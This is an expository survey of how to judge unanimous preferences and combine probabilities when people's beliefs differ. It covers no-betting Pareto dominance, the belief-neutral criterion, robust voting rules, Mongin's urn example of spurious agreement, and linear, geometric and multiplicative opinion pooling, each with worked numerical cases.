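No formula that combines probabilities one event at a time and treats the judges alike will always follow the judges when they agree. Suppose a project succeeds if both events in at least one of three pairs happen, and all six events are independent. Each of three judges gives 90 percent to both events in a different pair and 10 percent to the other four events. Every judge then puts the chance of success at about 81 percent. Now suppose instead that each judge's two 90 percents fall in different pairs, while each event still has one judge at 90 percent and two at 10 percent. Every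 judge then puts the chance of success at about 18 percent. The formula must give the same group probabilities in both cases, so the group calculates the same chance of success. If the group acts only when success is more likely than not, it will go against all the judges in one of the two cases.

### Investors and trustees

Nehring says that whether the group should defer to its members depends on why they are deciding together. He assumes they already know one another's judgements and have nothing left to discuss.

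The two investors are risking their own money. If the group invests because of the 25 percent figure, it relies on a belief that neither investor holds, and both know how the group arrived at that figure. Overruling them would be paternalistic. Nehring thinks the Pareto principle is strong here, because disagreement does not prove that either investor is irrational, and people may have a right to make mistakes with their own money.

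But suppose the same two people are trustees who must invest for a child. They have no personal stake, so what they want carries no weight of its own, and their judgements matter only as evidence. Nehring argues that if the evidence about each event is separate, the trustees' agreement about the project gives the group no additional reason to adopt the 9 percent, because their judgements about the individual events already contain everything relevant.

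If we rearranged their opinions so that one trustee gave 90 percent to both events and the other gave 10 percent to both, they would put the chance of success at 81 and 1 percent. They would no longer agree about the project, but the group would still have the same two opinions about each event. On Nehring's view, the group would have no reason to reach a different conclusion.

Nehring acknowledges that this leads to something like a paradox: either trustee acting alone should decline the investment, but the two together should make it, although neither has learned anything. He explains this by arguing that a group with a shared responsibility can have a belief of its own. This is hard to accept, since either trustee could later tell the child that both of them had expected to lose the money. The argument also depends on 50 percent being the right summary of 90 and 10 percent.

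In the railway example, the mayors are more like trustees than investors, because they forecast on behalf of their towns. Nehring leaves open what to do when people are both responsible for others and legitimately concerned for themselves.

### Unanimity about compound claims

Mongin (2008), in *Factoring out the impossibility of logical aggregation*, reached a related result for groups that must judge several connected propositions with the same rule. Earlier theorems required the group's view of any proposition to depend only on its members' views of that proposition. Mongin finds this unreasonable for compound claims, because if members accept that either the budget should be balanced or marijuana should be legalised, the group should also consider which of these each member supports.

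He therefore applied the requirement only to simple propositions, but added that the group must accept any proposition that everyone accepts, whether simple or compound. If the propositions are sufficiently connected, only dictatorship satisfies both conditions. Three reasons are sufficiently connected if the group must also judge whether at least one of them holds and whether all of them do. If everyone accepts that at least one holds, the group may have to accept a reason that only a third of its members support. If everyone denies that all of them hold, it may have to reject a reason that two thirds support. It cannot do both if it uses the same threshold for every reason. The groups in Nehring's theorem face only one decision and can choose their thresholds to suit it, so the theorem excludes fewer cases but is more troubling where it applies.

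Mongin blames the unanimity requirement. In the contract case, each judge accepts that there is a ground for setting the contract aside but rejects the grounds on which the others rely, so he would call their agreement spurious. If unanimity has to be respected only on simple propositions, a group can vote by majority on each reason and derive its other judgements from the results. Mongin expects many economists to resist weakening the requirement because it is so close to the Pareto principle. He suggests replacing yes-or-no judgements with probabilities as another possible solution.

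That would help the judges in the contract case. Suppose the three grounds are independent, and each judge gives a probability of 90 percent to the ground they accept and 10 percent to each of the others. The average for each ground is about 37 percent, so the court would still consider each one more likely false than true. But the chance that at least one holds is 1 − 0.633³, or about 75 percent, so the court could set the contract aside, as all three judges wish. Voting on each ground separately had led to the opposite result because it counted a 37 percent chance as zero.

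## Accept agreement that a common belief could justify

An observer can judge one unanimous preference without ranking every option. When two investors want to trade, the observer only has to decide whether their agreement is a good reason for that trade. Economists have proposed several tests for this narrower task. Most still require everyone to want the change but add a condition about beliefs. The restricted Pareto condition applies only when people agree on the probabilities, but a change can pass these tests even when they disagree. The tests are also less strict than Mongin's view, because people don't have to share their reasons.

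### Fruit, oil and a start-up

Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014) argue in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* that trade based on different tastes is easier to defend than trade based on incompatible beliefs, because tastes cannot be wrong. In their first example, Alice and Bob each have an apple and a banana. Alice values an apple as much as two bananas, and Bob values a banana as much as two apples, so both gain if Alice swaps her banana for Bob's apple.

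The earlier bet on the oil price, in which Ann puts the chance of a high price at 2/3 and Bill puts it at 1/3, has the same mathematical form. If Ann will have x₁ dollars when the price is high and x₂ dollars when it is low, her expected utility is

⅔x₁ + ⅓x₂

This formula also describes Alice's tastes if x₁ and x₂ are the numbers of apples and bananas she has. A standard market model therefore treats both trades as improvements, although Ann and Bill cannot both be right.

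To separate the two cases, Gilboa and colleagues define no-betting Pareto dominance by two conditions:

1. Everyone involved in the change strictly prefers it by their own beliefs.
2. There is a single probability distribution under which everyone involved would still strictly prefer it.

A person is involved if the change makes a difference to them in at least one state. The distribution in the second condition is hypothetical, so nobody has to believe it. Ann and Bill's bet fails this condition because Ann gains only if the probability of a high price is above 1/2, and Bill gains only if it is below 1/2.

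Their third example shows that people can disagree and still pass the test. Agnes, a computer scientist, has an idea for a company that needs a $1 million investment. She thinks it has a 90 percent chance of success but doesn't want to risk her own money. Barry, who runs a venture capital fund, puts the chance at only 30 percent, but he is neutral about risk and offers the $1 million for half the profit. Both would still want the deal if they agreed on Agnes's figure, on Barry's or on anything in between, so the deal doesn't depend on their disagreement.

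### Testing a trade without knowing anyone's beliefs

People's willingness to trade is enough to establish the first condition. The second depends on their utilities and the outcomes of the two options, not on what anyone actually believes. An observer who knows the utilities can therefore apply the test without finding out anyone's beliefs.

Gilboa and colleagues prove that the second condition can be stated in terms of weighted sums of utilities, where each person involved has a weight of zero or more and the weights add up to 1. A suitable common belief exists exactly when, for every such choice of weights, the change raises the weighted sum in at least one state.

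With equal weights, the oil bet leaves the sum unchanged whatever the price, so no common belief can justify it. In the start-up case, Agnes and Barry are both better off if the company succeeds. Success therefore raises the sum for any choice of weights, and the deal passes.

The proof uses a game in which one player picks a state, the other picks a person, and the first player's payoff is whatever that person gains from the change in that state. If both pick at random, the first player's probabilities of picking each state amount to a belief, and the second player's probabilities of picking each person amount to a set of weights. A suitable common belief guarantees the first player a positive average payoff, whichever person the second player picks. By the minimax theorem of game theory, such a belief exists exactly when, for every set of weights, the first player could get a positive average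 payoff by learning the weights and then picking the best state.

The test is called "no-betting" because pure bets never pass it. Gilboa and colleagues define a bet as a change that everyone involved wants, that starts with each person's wealth being the same in every state, and that doesn't increase the total amount of money in any state. They assume that everyone wants more money and nobody likes risk for its own sake. Such people exchange a certain sum for an uncertain one only if they expect more money on average. If they all shared one belief, every bettor's average would have to rise under that belief, which is impossible when the total doesn't rise in any state.

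In reality nobody's wealth is the same in every state. Two friends who bet on a football match may also face illness or a stock market crash. Gilboa and colleagues suggest that the result could cover such bets if the friends' other risks are independent of the match.

Trades that share risk can still pass this test. Suppose Ann will have $70 in a wet year and $30 in a dry one, Bill will have the reverse, and both are equally averse to risk. A trade that leaves Ann with $60 in a wet year and $40 in a dry one, and Bill with the reverse, passes because both would want it if they thought wet and dry years equally likely. A trade that leaves Ann with $80 and $20, and Bill with the reverse, increases both people's risk. They would both want it only if their beliefs differed, which an observer can tell from the amounts alone.

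Gilboa and colleagues show that when a trade fails the test, a bookmaker who sees it and knows the traders' utilities can design a bet that at least two of them would accept even if they were fully insured. The bookmaker doesn't need to know the traders' beliefs and can guarantee a profit by deducting a fee. A trade that passes the test doesn't allow this, because people with identical beliefs might have made it.

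Gilboa and colleagues are cautious about policy but describe how a regulator could use the test. A pension fund and an investment bank that want to trade would list the possible states, their holdings and a single belief under which neither loses. The regulator would set the utility functions in advance, for example by requiring the pension fund to be more averse to risk than the bank. Gilboa and colleagues think the case for such a rule is strongest when institutions manage other people's money.

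Fixing the utilities in advance also addresses Duffie's concern that traders can explain almost any trade by claiming that money matters more to them in some circumstances. But the regulator then judges trades by the utilities it thinks traders ought to have, which may differ from the ones they do have.

### Judging a trade by everyone's beliefs

In *Pareto Efficiency with Different Beliefs*, Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues (2014) propose a stricter test, in which each person must expect the change to benefit everyone involved, not just themselves. Expected utility is an average over states, so a change that raises a person's expected utility under two beliefs also raises it under any average of them. A change that passes the test therefore raises everyone's expected utility under any average of the group's beliefs.

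Gayer and colleagues use two parents to explain how the two tests differ. A mother whose children want to trade with each other may suspect that one of them is mistaken. If she can't tell which, she can ask them for one consistent story that explains why both should gain. Her request leads to no-betting Pareto dominance. A father whose daughter wants to trade with a stranger may ask her whether the stranger will gain too. If she thinks he won't, she is taking advantage of what she believes is his mistake. The father's question leads to the stricter test.

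They also work out the figures for the start-up. If the company succeeds, it will be worth $10 million, and Agnes and Barry will gain $4.5 million each after Barry recovers his investment. If it fails, Barry will lose $1 million and Agnes nothing. At a probability of success p, Barry expects to gain

4.5p − (1 − p) = 5.5p − 1 million dollars

so he wants the deal if p is above about 18 percent. Agnes wants it at any probability above zero. Their estimates of 90 and 30 percent both meet these conditions, and the deal passes the stricter test too.

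A second entrepreneur, Ada, has no money to lose, but would have to work sixteen hours a day for three years. She too puts the chance of success at 90 percent, while her investor, Babbage, puts it at 30 percent. Suppose she would accept three such years for $2 million. If p is the chance of success, the deal is worth 4.5p − 2 to her, in millions of dollars, which is positive only if p is above about 44 percent. The deal passes the no-betting test, since both would want it at 90 percent, but fails the stricter one. Babbage is willing to invest even though, by his own estimate, the deal would be bad for Ada.

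It is less clear that Babbage is doing anything wrong. Ada knows what the work involves and may know more about her invention than he does. If investors could finance only founders who made the same decisions they would, many founders would get no money.

### The pillow bet

A third approach does not use people's own preferences as a condition. *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs* (Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong, 2014) illustrates it with a story about the economists Joe Stiglitz and Bob Wilson. Joe was 90 percent sure that a pillow had a natural filling, and Bob was 90 percent sure that it was artificial. They bet $100 on it, although they could settle the bet only by cutting open the pillow, which would cost $50 to replace.

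In a 2012 presentation of the idea, Brunnermeier and colleagues assume that the two men share this cost. Each then expects to gain

0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 100 − 25 = 55 dollars

In the 2014 version, the winner pays for the pillow, so each expects only $35. Either way, the $100 just moves from one man to the other, and together they lose $50.

The belief-neutral criterion generalises this reasoning. An observer considers every weighted average of the people's beliefs and reaches a verdict only if all of these averages lead to the same one. One version compares two options by a weighted sum of everyone's expected utilities. If Joe and Bob are risk-neutral and their utilities get equal weight, not betting is better under every average of their beliefs.

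The other version avoids choosing weights. An allocation is inefficient if, under each of the beliefs, some feasible alternative, which may differ between beliefs, would make at least one person better off and nobody worse off. When Joe and Bob share the cost, Joe's belief implies that he will gain $55 on average and Bob will lose $105. If Bob gave Joe $55 and they left the pillow alone, Joe would be as well off and Bob would lose $50 less. Under Bob's belief, Joe could pay Bob instead, and a suitable payment exists for every belief in between.

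Brunnermeier and colleagues compare the bet to an externality, a harm that one person's action does to someone else. Each man thinks his bet will harm the other, who doesn't expect it to. The researchers therefore extend the libertarian rule that people may do as they like unless they harm others, and judge the harm by the beliefs of the person who causes it. According to a footnote, one of the three disagrees with using the word this way. A defender of the ex ante principle could also object that Bob agreed to take the risk, unlike people who suffer from a factory's smoke.

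The loss can be harder to see in a financial market. In the 2012 presentation, two traders both think an asset is worth $50 to someone who has to keep it. They know that news is coming and they will interpret it differently. After good news, one will value the asset at $90 and the other at $75. After bad news, they will value it at $10 and $25. An owner can hope to sell to whichever trader is more optimistic, for $90 or $25. Both kinds of news are equally likely, so the asset costs $57.50 before the news, more than either trader thinks it is worth to keep. The asset pays the same amount whoever owns it, so if each sale has a cost, trading reduces their combined wealth under every belief.

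The criterion can also support a rule that doesn't prevent harm to others. Suppose drivers agree on the average risk of an accident, but each thinks their own risk is lower and so doesn't wear a seat belt. Brunnermeier and colleagues exclude any belief that conflicts with a statistic everyone accepts. The drivers can't all be safer than average, so the observer can approve a seat-belt law without knowing which of them are wrong.

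Brunnermeier and colleagues accept that their criterion is paternalistic, but they limit it to conflicts within a group. If one woman puts most of her savings into a single company's shares, the criterion doesn't justify stopping her. It also requires the observer to be sure that some people's beliefs are distorted. Joe and Bob might have bet for fun, which the observer could check by asking them. Sometimes the evidence is less direct, as when people invest heavily in their own employer and tend to lose money on it. They would invest elsewhere if they wanted insurance, and their losses suggest that they have no inside knowledge, so a mistaken belief is the most likely explanation.

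### Mapping the possible truths

*A Case for Incomplete Markets* (Blume, Cogley and colleagues, 2015) describes a vote on a project that will benefit only one of N equal groups. Each group is certain that it will be the one that benefits. With ten groups, everyone supports the project, although everyone knows that it will leave 90 percent of them worse off.

They would like to judge policies by the true probabilities, but neither traders nor market designers know them. They therefore calculate which probabilities, if true, would make a restriction on trade an improvement.

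In a simple case, two people share one unit of a good and both have logarithmic utility. The first gives state 1 a probability of 0.6, and the second gives it 0.4. If they trade freely, the first ends up with 0.6 units in state 1 and 0.4 in state 2, while the second gets the reverse. An even split would be better for both only if the true probability of state 1 is between about 0.45 and 0.55. Outside this range, one of them benefits from the trade.

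The range is much wider if we add up their utilities. Trading gives a total of ln 0.6 + ln 0.4, or about −1.43, in either state. The even split gives 2 ln 0.5, or about −1.39, so it is better whatever the true probability. The case for restricting trade thus depends more on whether we may weigh one person's gain against another's loss than on the probabilities.

Blume and colleagues use simulations to draw such maps for more realistic markets. They think there is a strong initial case for a restriction that would improve welfare under a large set of possible probabilities. But this is persuasive only if the true probabilities are reasonably likely to be in that set, and an observer who assumes so already has a belief about them. Blume and colleagues say they know of no compelling way to judge welfare when beliefs differ, and that the ex ante principle is not compelling either.

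### The four cases compared

The table applies each approach to the duel, the oil bet, the start-up and the pillow bet. Ann and Bill are neutral about risk, and Joe and Bob share the cost of the pillow. The last row gives the true probabilities at which a ban would leave both people better off. These are the probabilities that the first duellist wins and that the pillow has a natural filling.

| Test | Duel | Oil bet | Start-up | Pillow bet |
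|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both want it by their own beliefs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No-betting Pareto dominance | Fails | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| Everyone's beliefs | Fails | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| Belief-neutral criterion, equal weights | Worse than no duel | Equal to no bet | Better than no deal | Worse than no bet |
| True probabilities at which a ban helps both | About 17 to 83 percent | None | None | 37.5 to 62.5 percent |

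The oil bet fails the two tests that require a belief favourable to both people, but the belief-neutral criterion does not reject it, because the bet wastes nothing and neither person minds risk. If each person's utility were instead the square root of their money, total utility would be 2 without the bet and about 1.41 with it, whatever happened to the oil price, and the criterion would reject the bet. The criterion therefore rules out the waste and extra risk that conflicting beliefs cause, but it does not reject a bet just because the beliefs conflict.

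The unweighted version of the criterion gives different results in two cases. Under the first duellist's belief, fighting is worth 0.10 to him, so calling off the duel would make him slightly worse off. The duel is inefficient under that belief only if his opponent can compensate him, for example with money. The start-up deal is better than no deal under every belief between Agnes's and Barry's, but it is still inefficient. Barry doesn't mind risk and Agnes does, so whatever probability p they agreed on, a fixed payment of $4.5p million would make her better off and cost him the same on average.

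### Which common beliefs should count

The no-betting test allows any common belief, whereas the belief-neutral criterion normally considers only averages of the beliefs people actually hold. Gilboa and colleagues defend the wider range with a case in which two people hold quite similar beliefs.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amy's probability | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Bruce's probability | 0.3 | 0.325 | 0.375 |
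| Amy's gain from the change | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Bruce's gain from the change | −1 | +1 | 0 |

Amy wants the change because she thinks state 1 is more likely than state 3, and Bruce wants it because he thinks state 2 is more likely than state 1. A common belief could justify the change for both only if it made state 2 the most likely and state 3 the least likely. Amy and Bruce both consider state 3 at least as likely as state 2, so no average of their beliefs would work. But probabilities of 0.325, 0.375 and 0.3 for states 1, 2 and 3 would, and they are close to what both already think. Gilboa and colleagues argue that if we know at least one of them is wrong, we can't rule out that both are.

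This freedom can be abused. Suppose Abigail and Bart each have two units of income and can invest them in a project. It returns 3 to Abigail and 0 to Bart in state 1, 0 to Abigail and 3 to Bart in state 2, and 4 to each in state 3. Abigail is certain of state 1 and Bart is certain of state 2. The project passes the no-betting test because both would gain on average if the three states were equally likely. But both are certain that state 3, the only one in which both gain, will not happen.

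Gilboa and colleagues admit that one could justify almost anything by adding a state in which the change brings everyone eternal bliss. Even the duel would pass if we added a state in which both men miss and become friends, which each values at +1. If they thought this had a probability of 0.8 and otherwise gave each man an even chance of winning, which is worth −2 to each, each would expect 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 from fighting. The duel would pass even though both men consider this outcome impossible. The test's reliability therefore depends on the list of states, and the people who want a trade may be the ones who draw up the list.

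Qu (2017), in *Belief-Consistent-Pareto Dominance*, proposes a compromise. The common belief must keep any probability on which everyone already agrees, but it need not lie between the actual beliefs. This excludes the reconciled duellists and Abigail and Bart's state 3. It still allows the change that Amy and Bruce want, because they don't agree on the probability of any uncertain event.

Qu's own example is another pillow, which may contain feathers, polyester or goose down. Alice and Bob both give goose down a probability of 0.1. Alice gives polyester 0.8 and feathers 0.1, and Bob gives them the reverse. If the pillow contains goose down, they will sell it and make $30 each. Otherwise the winner will get $10 and the loser will pay $100, including the cost of the pillow. Each therefore expects to gain

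0.8 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 + 0.1 × 30 = 1 dollar

The bet passes the no-betting test because both would want it if they believed goose down had a probability of 0.7 and feathers 0.2. Qu rejects that belief because both actually put goose down at 0.1. At that probability, they lose an average of $75 between them, so under any shared belief that puts goose down at 0.1, at least one of them would expect to lose.

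Qu's rule depends heavily on exact agreement. If Bob gave goose down a probability of 0.11 and feathers 0.79, he would still want the bet, but he and Alice would no longer agree exactly about anything uncertain. The rule would then once again allow the belief that goose down has a probability of 0.7. The rule also requires the observer to know people's beliefs, so it loses the main practical advantage of the no-betting test.

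### Cases that stay unranked

None of these tests ranks every pair of options. No-betting Pareto dominance doesn't rank Joe and Bob's bet above leaving the pillow alone, but it doesn't rank the bet lower either, because both men want to bet. Failing one of these tests therefore removes an argument for a change but isn't an argument against it.

The belief-neutral criterion does condemn the pillow bet, but a small change to the story is enough to prevent a verdict. Suppose Bob is 90 percent sure that the pillow is poisonous, while Joe is 90 percent sure that it is harmless. Destroying a poisonous pillow would bring a benefit of $100, which Brunnermeier and colleagues assign to Bob, and no one would need to replace it. If the probability of poison is q, the bet changes the men's combined wealth by

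100q − 50(1 − q) = 150q − 50

on average. This is −$35 under Joe's belief and +$85 under Bob's, so neither option is better under every belief. When nothing is clearly efficient or inefficient, Brunnermeier and colleagues advise the observer not to intervene. This gives the benefit of the doubt to whatever the market produces, and it means that a more extreme belief can protect a bet that the observer would otherwise condemn.

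Blume and colleagues see a general trade-off. An observer who requires an option to be better under many beliefs can rank very few options, while one who allows a different belief for each comparison can rank more, but the rankings may be inconsistent with each other. No-betting Pareto dominance never ranks options in a circle, but it can rank A above B and B above C without ranking A above C.

The warehouse mayor is 90 percent sure that the new railway will carry mainly freight, while the visitors' mayor is 90 percent sure that it will carry mainly passengers.

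| | Warehouse mayor (freight, passengers) | Visitors' mayor (freight, passengers) |
|---|---|---|
| First project | +1, −4 | +1, 0 |
| Second project | 0, +1 | −4, +1 |
| Both together | +1, −3 | −3, +1 |

Both mayors want each project. The first passes the no-betting test because both would want it if freight had a probability of 0.9, and the second passes because both would want it if passengers had that probability. But the warehouse mayor gains from the two projects together only if the probability of freight is above 3/4, and the visitors' mayor gains only if it is below 1/4. No single probability meets both conditions, so the package fails the test. It also loses two units in total whatever the railway carries. A regulator that approved the projects one at a time would therefore allow a bet that it would have rejected as a single proposal.

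The test based on everyone's beliefs avoids this problem. If both steps are better for everyone under each person's belief, the whole move is too. But the test would have rejected both projects at the start.

### Choosing a voting rule

The same reasoning applies when a group chooses how to make its future decisions. Nakada, Nitzan and Ui (2025), in *Robust Voting under Uncertainty*, imagine people who must decide whether to adopt a two-thirds rule for a vote on an amendment. Some want the amendment and others oppose it, but each group believes that more than two thirds of voters are on its side. Everyone supports the rule because each group expects it to produce the result it wants. But only one group can win, so no shared belief could make both think that they will probably win.

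Nakada and colleagues therefore judge rules by a common set of possible beliefs about how people will vote. They measure how often each voter can expect the group's decision to match their own vote. If nobody can expect a match more than half the time, reversing every decision would serve everyone at least as well. A rule is robust if, under every belief in the set, at least one voter can expect a match more than half the time. When the set consists of all averages of the voters' own beliefs, robustness amounts to the belief-neutral criterion applied to a choice between a rule and its reverse.

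Suppose nine people use a two-thirds rule, so a proposal needs six votes. If exactly five people support each proposal, the group will reject every one. If everyone is equally likely to be among those five, each person gets their way only 4/9 of the time. Reversing every decision would raise this to 5/9.

If any pattern of votes is possible, the only robust rules are weighted majority rules that never produce a tie. Under these rules, each voter has a fixed weight of zero or more, and the side with the greater total weight wins. If the rule must also treat all voters alike, the only option is simple majority voting with an odd number of voters. With an even number, votes can tie, so the group has to give someone a casting vote, as the US Senate does.

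Nakada and colleagues also consider what happens if each voter judges the rule by their own belief, whatever it may be. Unless one voter always gets their way, for each voter there is some pattern of votes in which they lose. If each voter were certain of facing such a pattern, they would all prefer the reverse of the rule. Dictatorship is the only rule that can never be unanimously opposed in this way, so majority rule passes only when everyone's prospects are judged by the same beliefs.

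## When a shared belief is poor evidence

Many of the proposals above are cautious about unanimity when people disagree about the facts, but they usually require the observer to adopt a belief that everyone shares. The restricted Pareto condition has this consequence, and so does averaging probabilities, which statisticians call linear pooling. But two people can each reason correctly and report the same probability, even though their reports together prove that the probability is wrong.

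### Two white balls

Mongin describes an urn with many black balls and a few white ones. Suppose 10 percent are white. Ann and Bob each draw a ball, look at it in private and put it back. An observer then asks each separately how likely it is that they drew an even number of white balls between them, meaning none or two. All three know the mix of balls and the procedure.

If Ann drew white, the number is even only if Bob drew white too, so she answers 0.1. If she drew black, it is even only if Bob drew black too, so she answers 0.9. Bob reasons the same way, so the observer can tell from each answer which ball that person drew.

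| What they drew | Their answers | Average | Number of white balls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both black | 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.9 | Even |
| One white, one black | 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.5 | Odd |
| Both white | 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.1 | Even |

If Ann and Bob both answer 0.1, the observer knows that both drew white and that the number must be even, but the average of their answers is still 0.1. In Mongin's own version, they say only whether an even or an odd number is more likely, which reveals just as much.

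Neither has made a mistake. Each has information that the other lacks, and only the observer has heard from both. Mongin expects similar trouble whenever people update on private information without hearing each other's answers, and the observer can infer something about that information from those answers.

### What they would say next

Suppose Ann and Bob hear each other's answers. Ann can reason as the observer did and conclude that Bob drew white, and he can conclude the same about her. Both change their answers from 0.1 to 1, and hearing the new answers doesn't change them again. The observer can now safely adopt their belief.

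Mongin connects this with a theorem Robert Aumann proved in 1976. Two people start with the same prior, meaning the probabilities they hold before receiving any private information, and update by Bayes' rule. If their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. Common knowledge is a demanding condition because both people must know the two probabilities, know that the other knows them, know that the other knows this, and so on without end.

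To prove this, let C be everything that is common knowledge between Ann and Bob. Ann may have seen any of several things consistent with C, but each must lead her to the same probability for the event, or her probability would not be common knowledge. The probability of the event given C alone is an average over these possibilities, so it must equal her probability. The same argument applies to Bob. Since they share a prior, the probability given C is the same for both of them, so their own probabilities must be equal.

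One exchange of answers is enough in the urn example. But Mongin conjectures that for any fixed number of exchanges, someone could construct a case in which the observer should still reject a unanimous judgement. He thinks only an unlimited exchange would make it safe to defer.

People can exchange probabilities forever without revealing everything they know. Suppose half the balls in the urn are white. Ann then answers 0.5 whichever ball she drew, and so does Bob. Their answers are equal and common knowledge, but neither learns anything from hearing them repeated, even though they could settle the question by showing each other the balls they drew. The observer has no better estimate than 0.5 here, so deferring to Ann and Bob does no harm.

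### Shared reasons are not enough

The most obvious remedy for spurious unanimity is to apply the Pareto principle only when people agree on both the probabilities and the utilities behind their preference. The urn creates a problem for this remedy too, because Mongin proves a lemma that counts against it. If the restricted principle applies to at least one case, and the observer maximises expected utility, the observer must also defer to unanimous judgements about which of two events is more likely.

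Suppose Ann and Bob both prefer outcome c to outcome c′. The restricted principle requires the observer to prefer c too. Since the zero point and unit of a utility function are arbitrary, we can give c the value 1 and c′ the value 0 for all three. A bet that yields c if E happens and c′ otherwise then has an expected utility of

P(E) × 1 + (1 − P(E)) × 0 = P(E)

and the reverse bet has an expected utility of 1 − P(E). If Ann and Bob both think E less likely than not, they both prefer the reverse bet, and for the same reasons. The observer must then prefer it as well. But an observer who maximises expected utility can prefer it only by also thinking E less likely than not.

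Suppose Ann and Bob want to win a holiday together, and the observer can buy them one of two tickets. One wins if they drew an even number of white balls between them, the other if they drew an odd number. Both drew white, so both want the odd ticket. They have the same values and give the same probabilities, so the restricted principle requires the observer to buy the odd ticket, even though the observer knows it will lose because they drew two white balls.

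Mongin is therefore not convinced that the restriction rescues the principle. In Savage's theory, an observer who always follows unanimous comparisons of probability must use a weighted average of people's probabilities. This is linear pooling, so the urn example is also an argument against it.

Subjective expected utility theory counts only probabilities and utilities as reasons, so by its standard Ann and Bob share their reasons even though they base their beliefs on different balls. A stricter principle could require people to share their evidence as well, but an observer who knew enough about the evidence to apply that principle would have little need to rely on their agreement.

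*Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness* (2019) offers another reply, on which principles of this kind apply when people's private information is either hidden from the observer or already common knowledge. This works well if the observer could learn the information only by seeing it directly. But Mongin's observer sees no ball and works out what Ann and Bob drew from their answers, which are what the principle is supposed to combine. The reply therefore has to exclude every case in which people's answers reveal something about what they know, and observers often consult experts to learn what they know.

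### Agreement that would not survive a conversation

Mongin and Pivato use the term "complementary ignorance" for cases in which people agree only because each of them lacks what the others know. An example is their card game, in which both players gave the Joker a probability of 4 percent. Pivato and Tchouante use the idea to argue against the restricted Pareto condition. The three parties in their example start with different priors, but they note that the problem can also arise when everyone starts with the same prior.

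Suppose one of four pumps has a fault. Two engineers and the observer agree at first on how likely each pump is to be the faulty one. Each of them then inspects part of the network and rules out two pumps.

| | North | East | South | Central |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's prior | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Ann, after ruling out East and South | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Bob, after ruling out North and South | 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 |
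| Observer, after ruling out North and East | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

A repair crew has time to check either the three outer pumps or the central one. Two engineers and an observer all think that checking the outer pumps has a 75 percent chance of finding the fault, so both engineers want to send the crew there. The engineers agree on the relevant probabilities and on what counts as success, so the restricted Pareto condition requires the observer to share their preference. But the combined findings of any two of the three people prove that the fault is at the central pump, so if they shared their findings, everyone would want to send the crew there instead.

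Pivato and Tchouante add that an observer who knows people's beliefs well enough to apply the condition already knows enough to avoid the mistake, because the zeros show what each person has ruled out. Averaging hides this: the average of Ann's and Bob's probabilities is 0.375 for both North and East, although Ann has ruled out East and Bob has ruled out North. The observer must be sure that the zeros come from inspections, since someone may give a pump a probability of zero out of prejudice.

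Their own condition on values is much less vulnerable because it covers only bets on such things as the distant decimal digits of a river's height. Someone who learns that the river will peak above 3 metres still thinks that the tenth decimal is almost equally likely to be any digit. Private information therefore can't create or destroy this kind of agreement. However, the condition gives the observer no guidance about the pumps.

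### Averaging and multiplying

*Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) compares three rules for combining people's probabilities. Suppose Ann and Bob both start by giving an event an even chance, and both report a probability of 0.7 after looking into it. Each then puts the odds at 7:3.

| Rule | Calculation | Group's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pooling | ½ × 0.7 + ½ × 0.7 | 0.7 |
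| Geometric pooling | Odds of √(7/3 × 7/3) = 7/3 | 0.7 |
| Multiplicative pooling | Odds of 7/3 × 7/3 = 49/9 | About 0.845 |

The right answer depends on the evidence behind the reports. If Ann and Bob read the same study, the second report adds nothing, and the group should stay at 0.7. If they ran separate studies of equal strength, each study multiplied the odds by 7/3, so someone who had seen both would have odds of 49/9. Dietrich and List therefore associate geometric pooling with shared information and multiplicative pooling with private information.

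Linear pooling also gives 0.7 here, but Dietrich and List think it can be justified only on procedural grounds, as a fair way to represent the members' opinions. If there are more than two possible states, it is the only rule that adopts the members' probabilities whenever they agree on all of them and bases the group's probability for each event only on the members' probabilities for that event. The second property lets a panel deal with one event at a time and prevents a chair from changing its forecast of snow by adding hail to the agenda. But the property is harder to defend as a way of using evidence, and Dietrich and List find it implausible for compound events such as "snow or wind", much as Mongin does for compound claims. Dietrich and List also warn that preserving unanimity may be a mistake if the aim is to reflect the evidence, even though it seems obviously right.

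In the urn example, an observer loses information by pooling reports one event at a time. Multiplying the odds from two reports of 0.1 gives odds of 1/81, which is even further from the truth than the average of the reports. Multiplication requires Ann's and Bob's draws to be independent given whether the total is even. The draws are independent of each other, but once we know whether the total is even, either ball reveals the colour of the other.

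The result is quite different if they report a probability for each combination of draws. Ann and Bob each give 0.1 to two white balls and 0.9 to their own ball being the only white one. Two white balls is the only combination that both consider possible, so geometric and multiplicative pooling give it a probability of 1. Linear pooling still gives it 0.1. The pump example works the same way, because the central pump is the only one that neither engineer has ruled out.

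### What lies behind two reports of 0.7

Simple multiplication assumes that people started with an even chance. If they shared some other prior, the observer has to correct for it, as *A Bayesian approach to compatibility, improvement, and pooling of quantum states* (2011) explains in a review of the classical rules. For two people, this means dividing the product of their odds by the prior odds, because the product has counted the prior twice. Suppose Ann and Bob both began at 0.9, and separate evidence brought each of them down to 0.7. The combined odds are

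(7/3 × 7/3) ÷ 9 = 49/81

which is a probability of about 0.38. Both still think the event more likely than not, but their evidence together makes it less likely than not.

People's evidence often overlaps only in part. Dietrich (2004), in *Opinion pooling under asymmetric information*, derives a simple rule for people with different information and a more complex one that can handle any overlap. With two people, the idea is to count shared evidence only once. If a public report moved Ann and Bob from 0.5 to 0.6, and separate private evidence then moved each of them to 0.7, the observer should multiply their odds and divide by 3/2, the odds after the public report. The result is a probability of about 0.78, between the answers for fully shared and fully separate evidence.

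Mistaking shared evidence for independent evidence causes a larger error as the group grows. If ten people start from an even prior, see separate evidence and each report a probability of 0.7, their reports together justify a probability above 99.9 percent. If all ten read the same newspaper article instead, their reports justify only 70 percent. AI raters that make the same mistakes present a similar problem. The ten numbers are identical in both cases, so the observer has to find out where they came from. Elkin and Pettigrew (2024) similarly conclude in *Opinion Pooling* that no single pooling rule suits every occasion.

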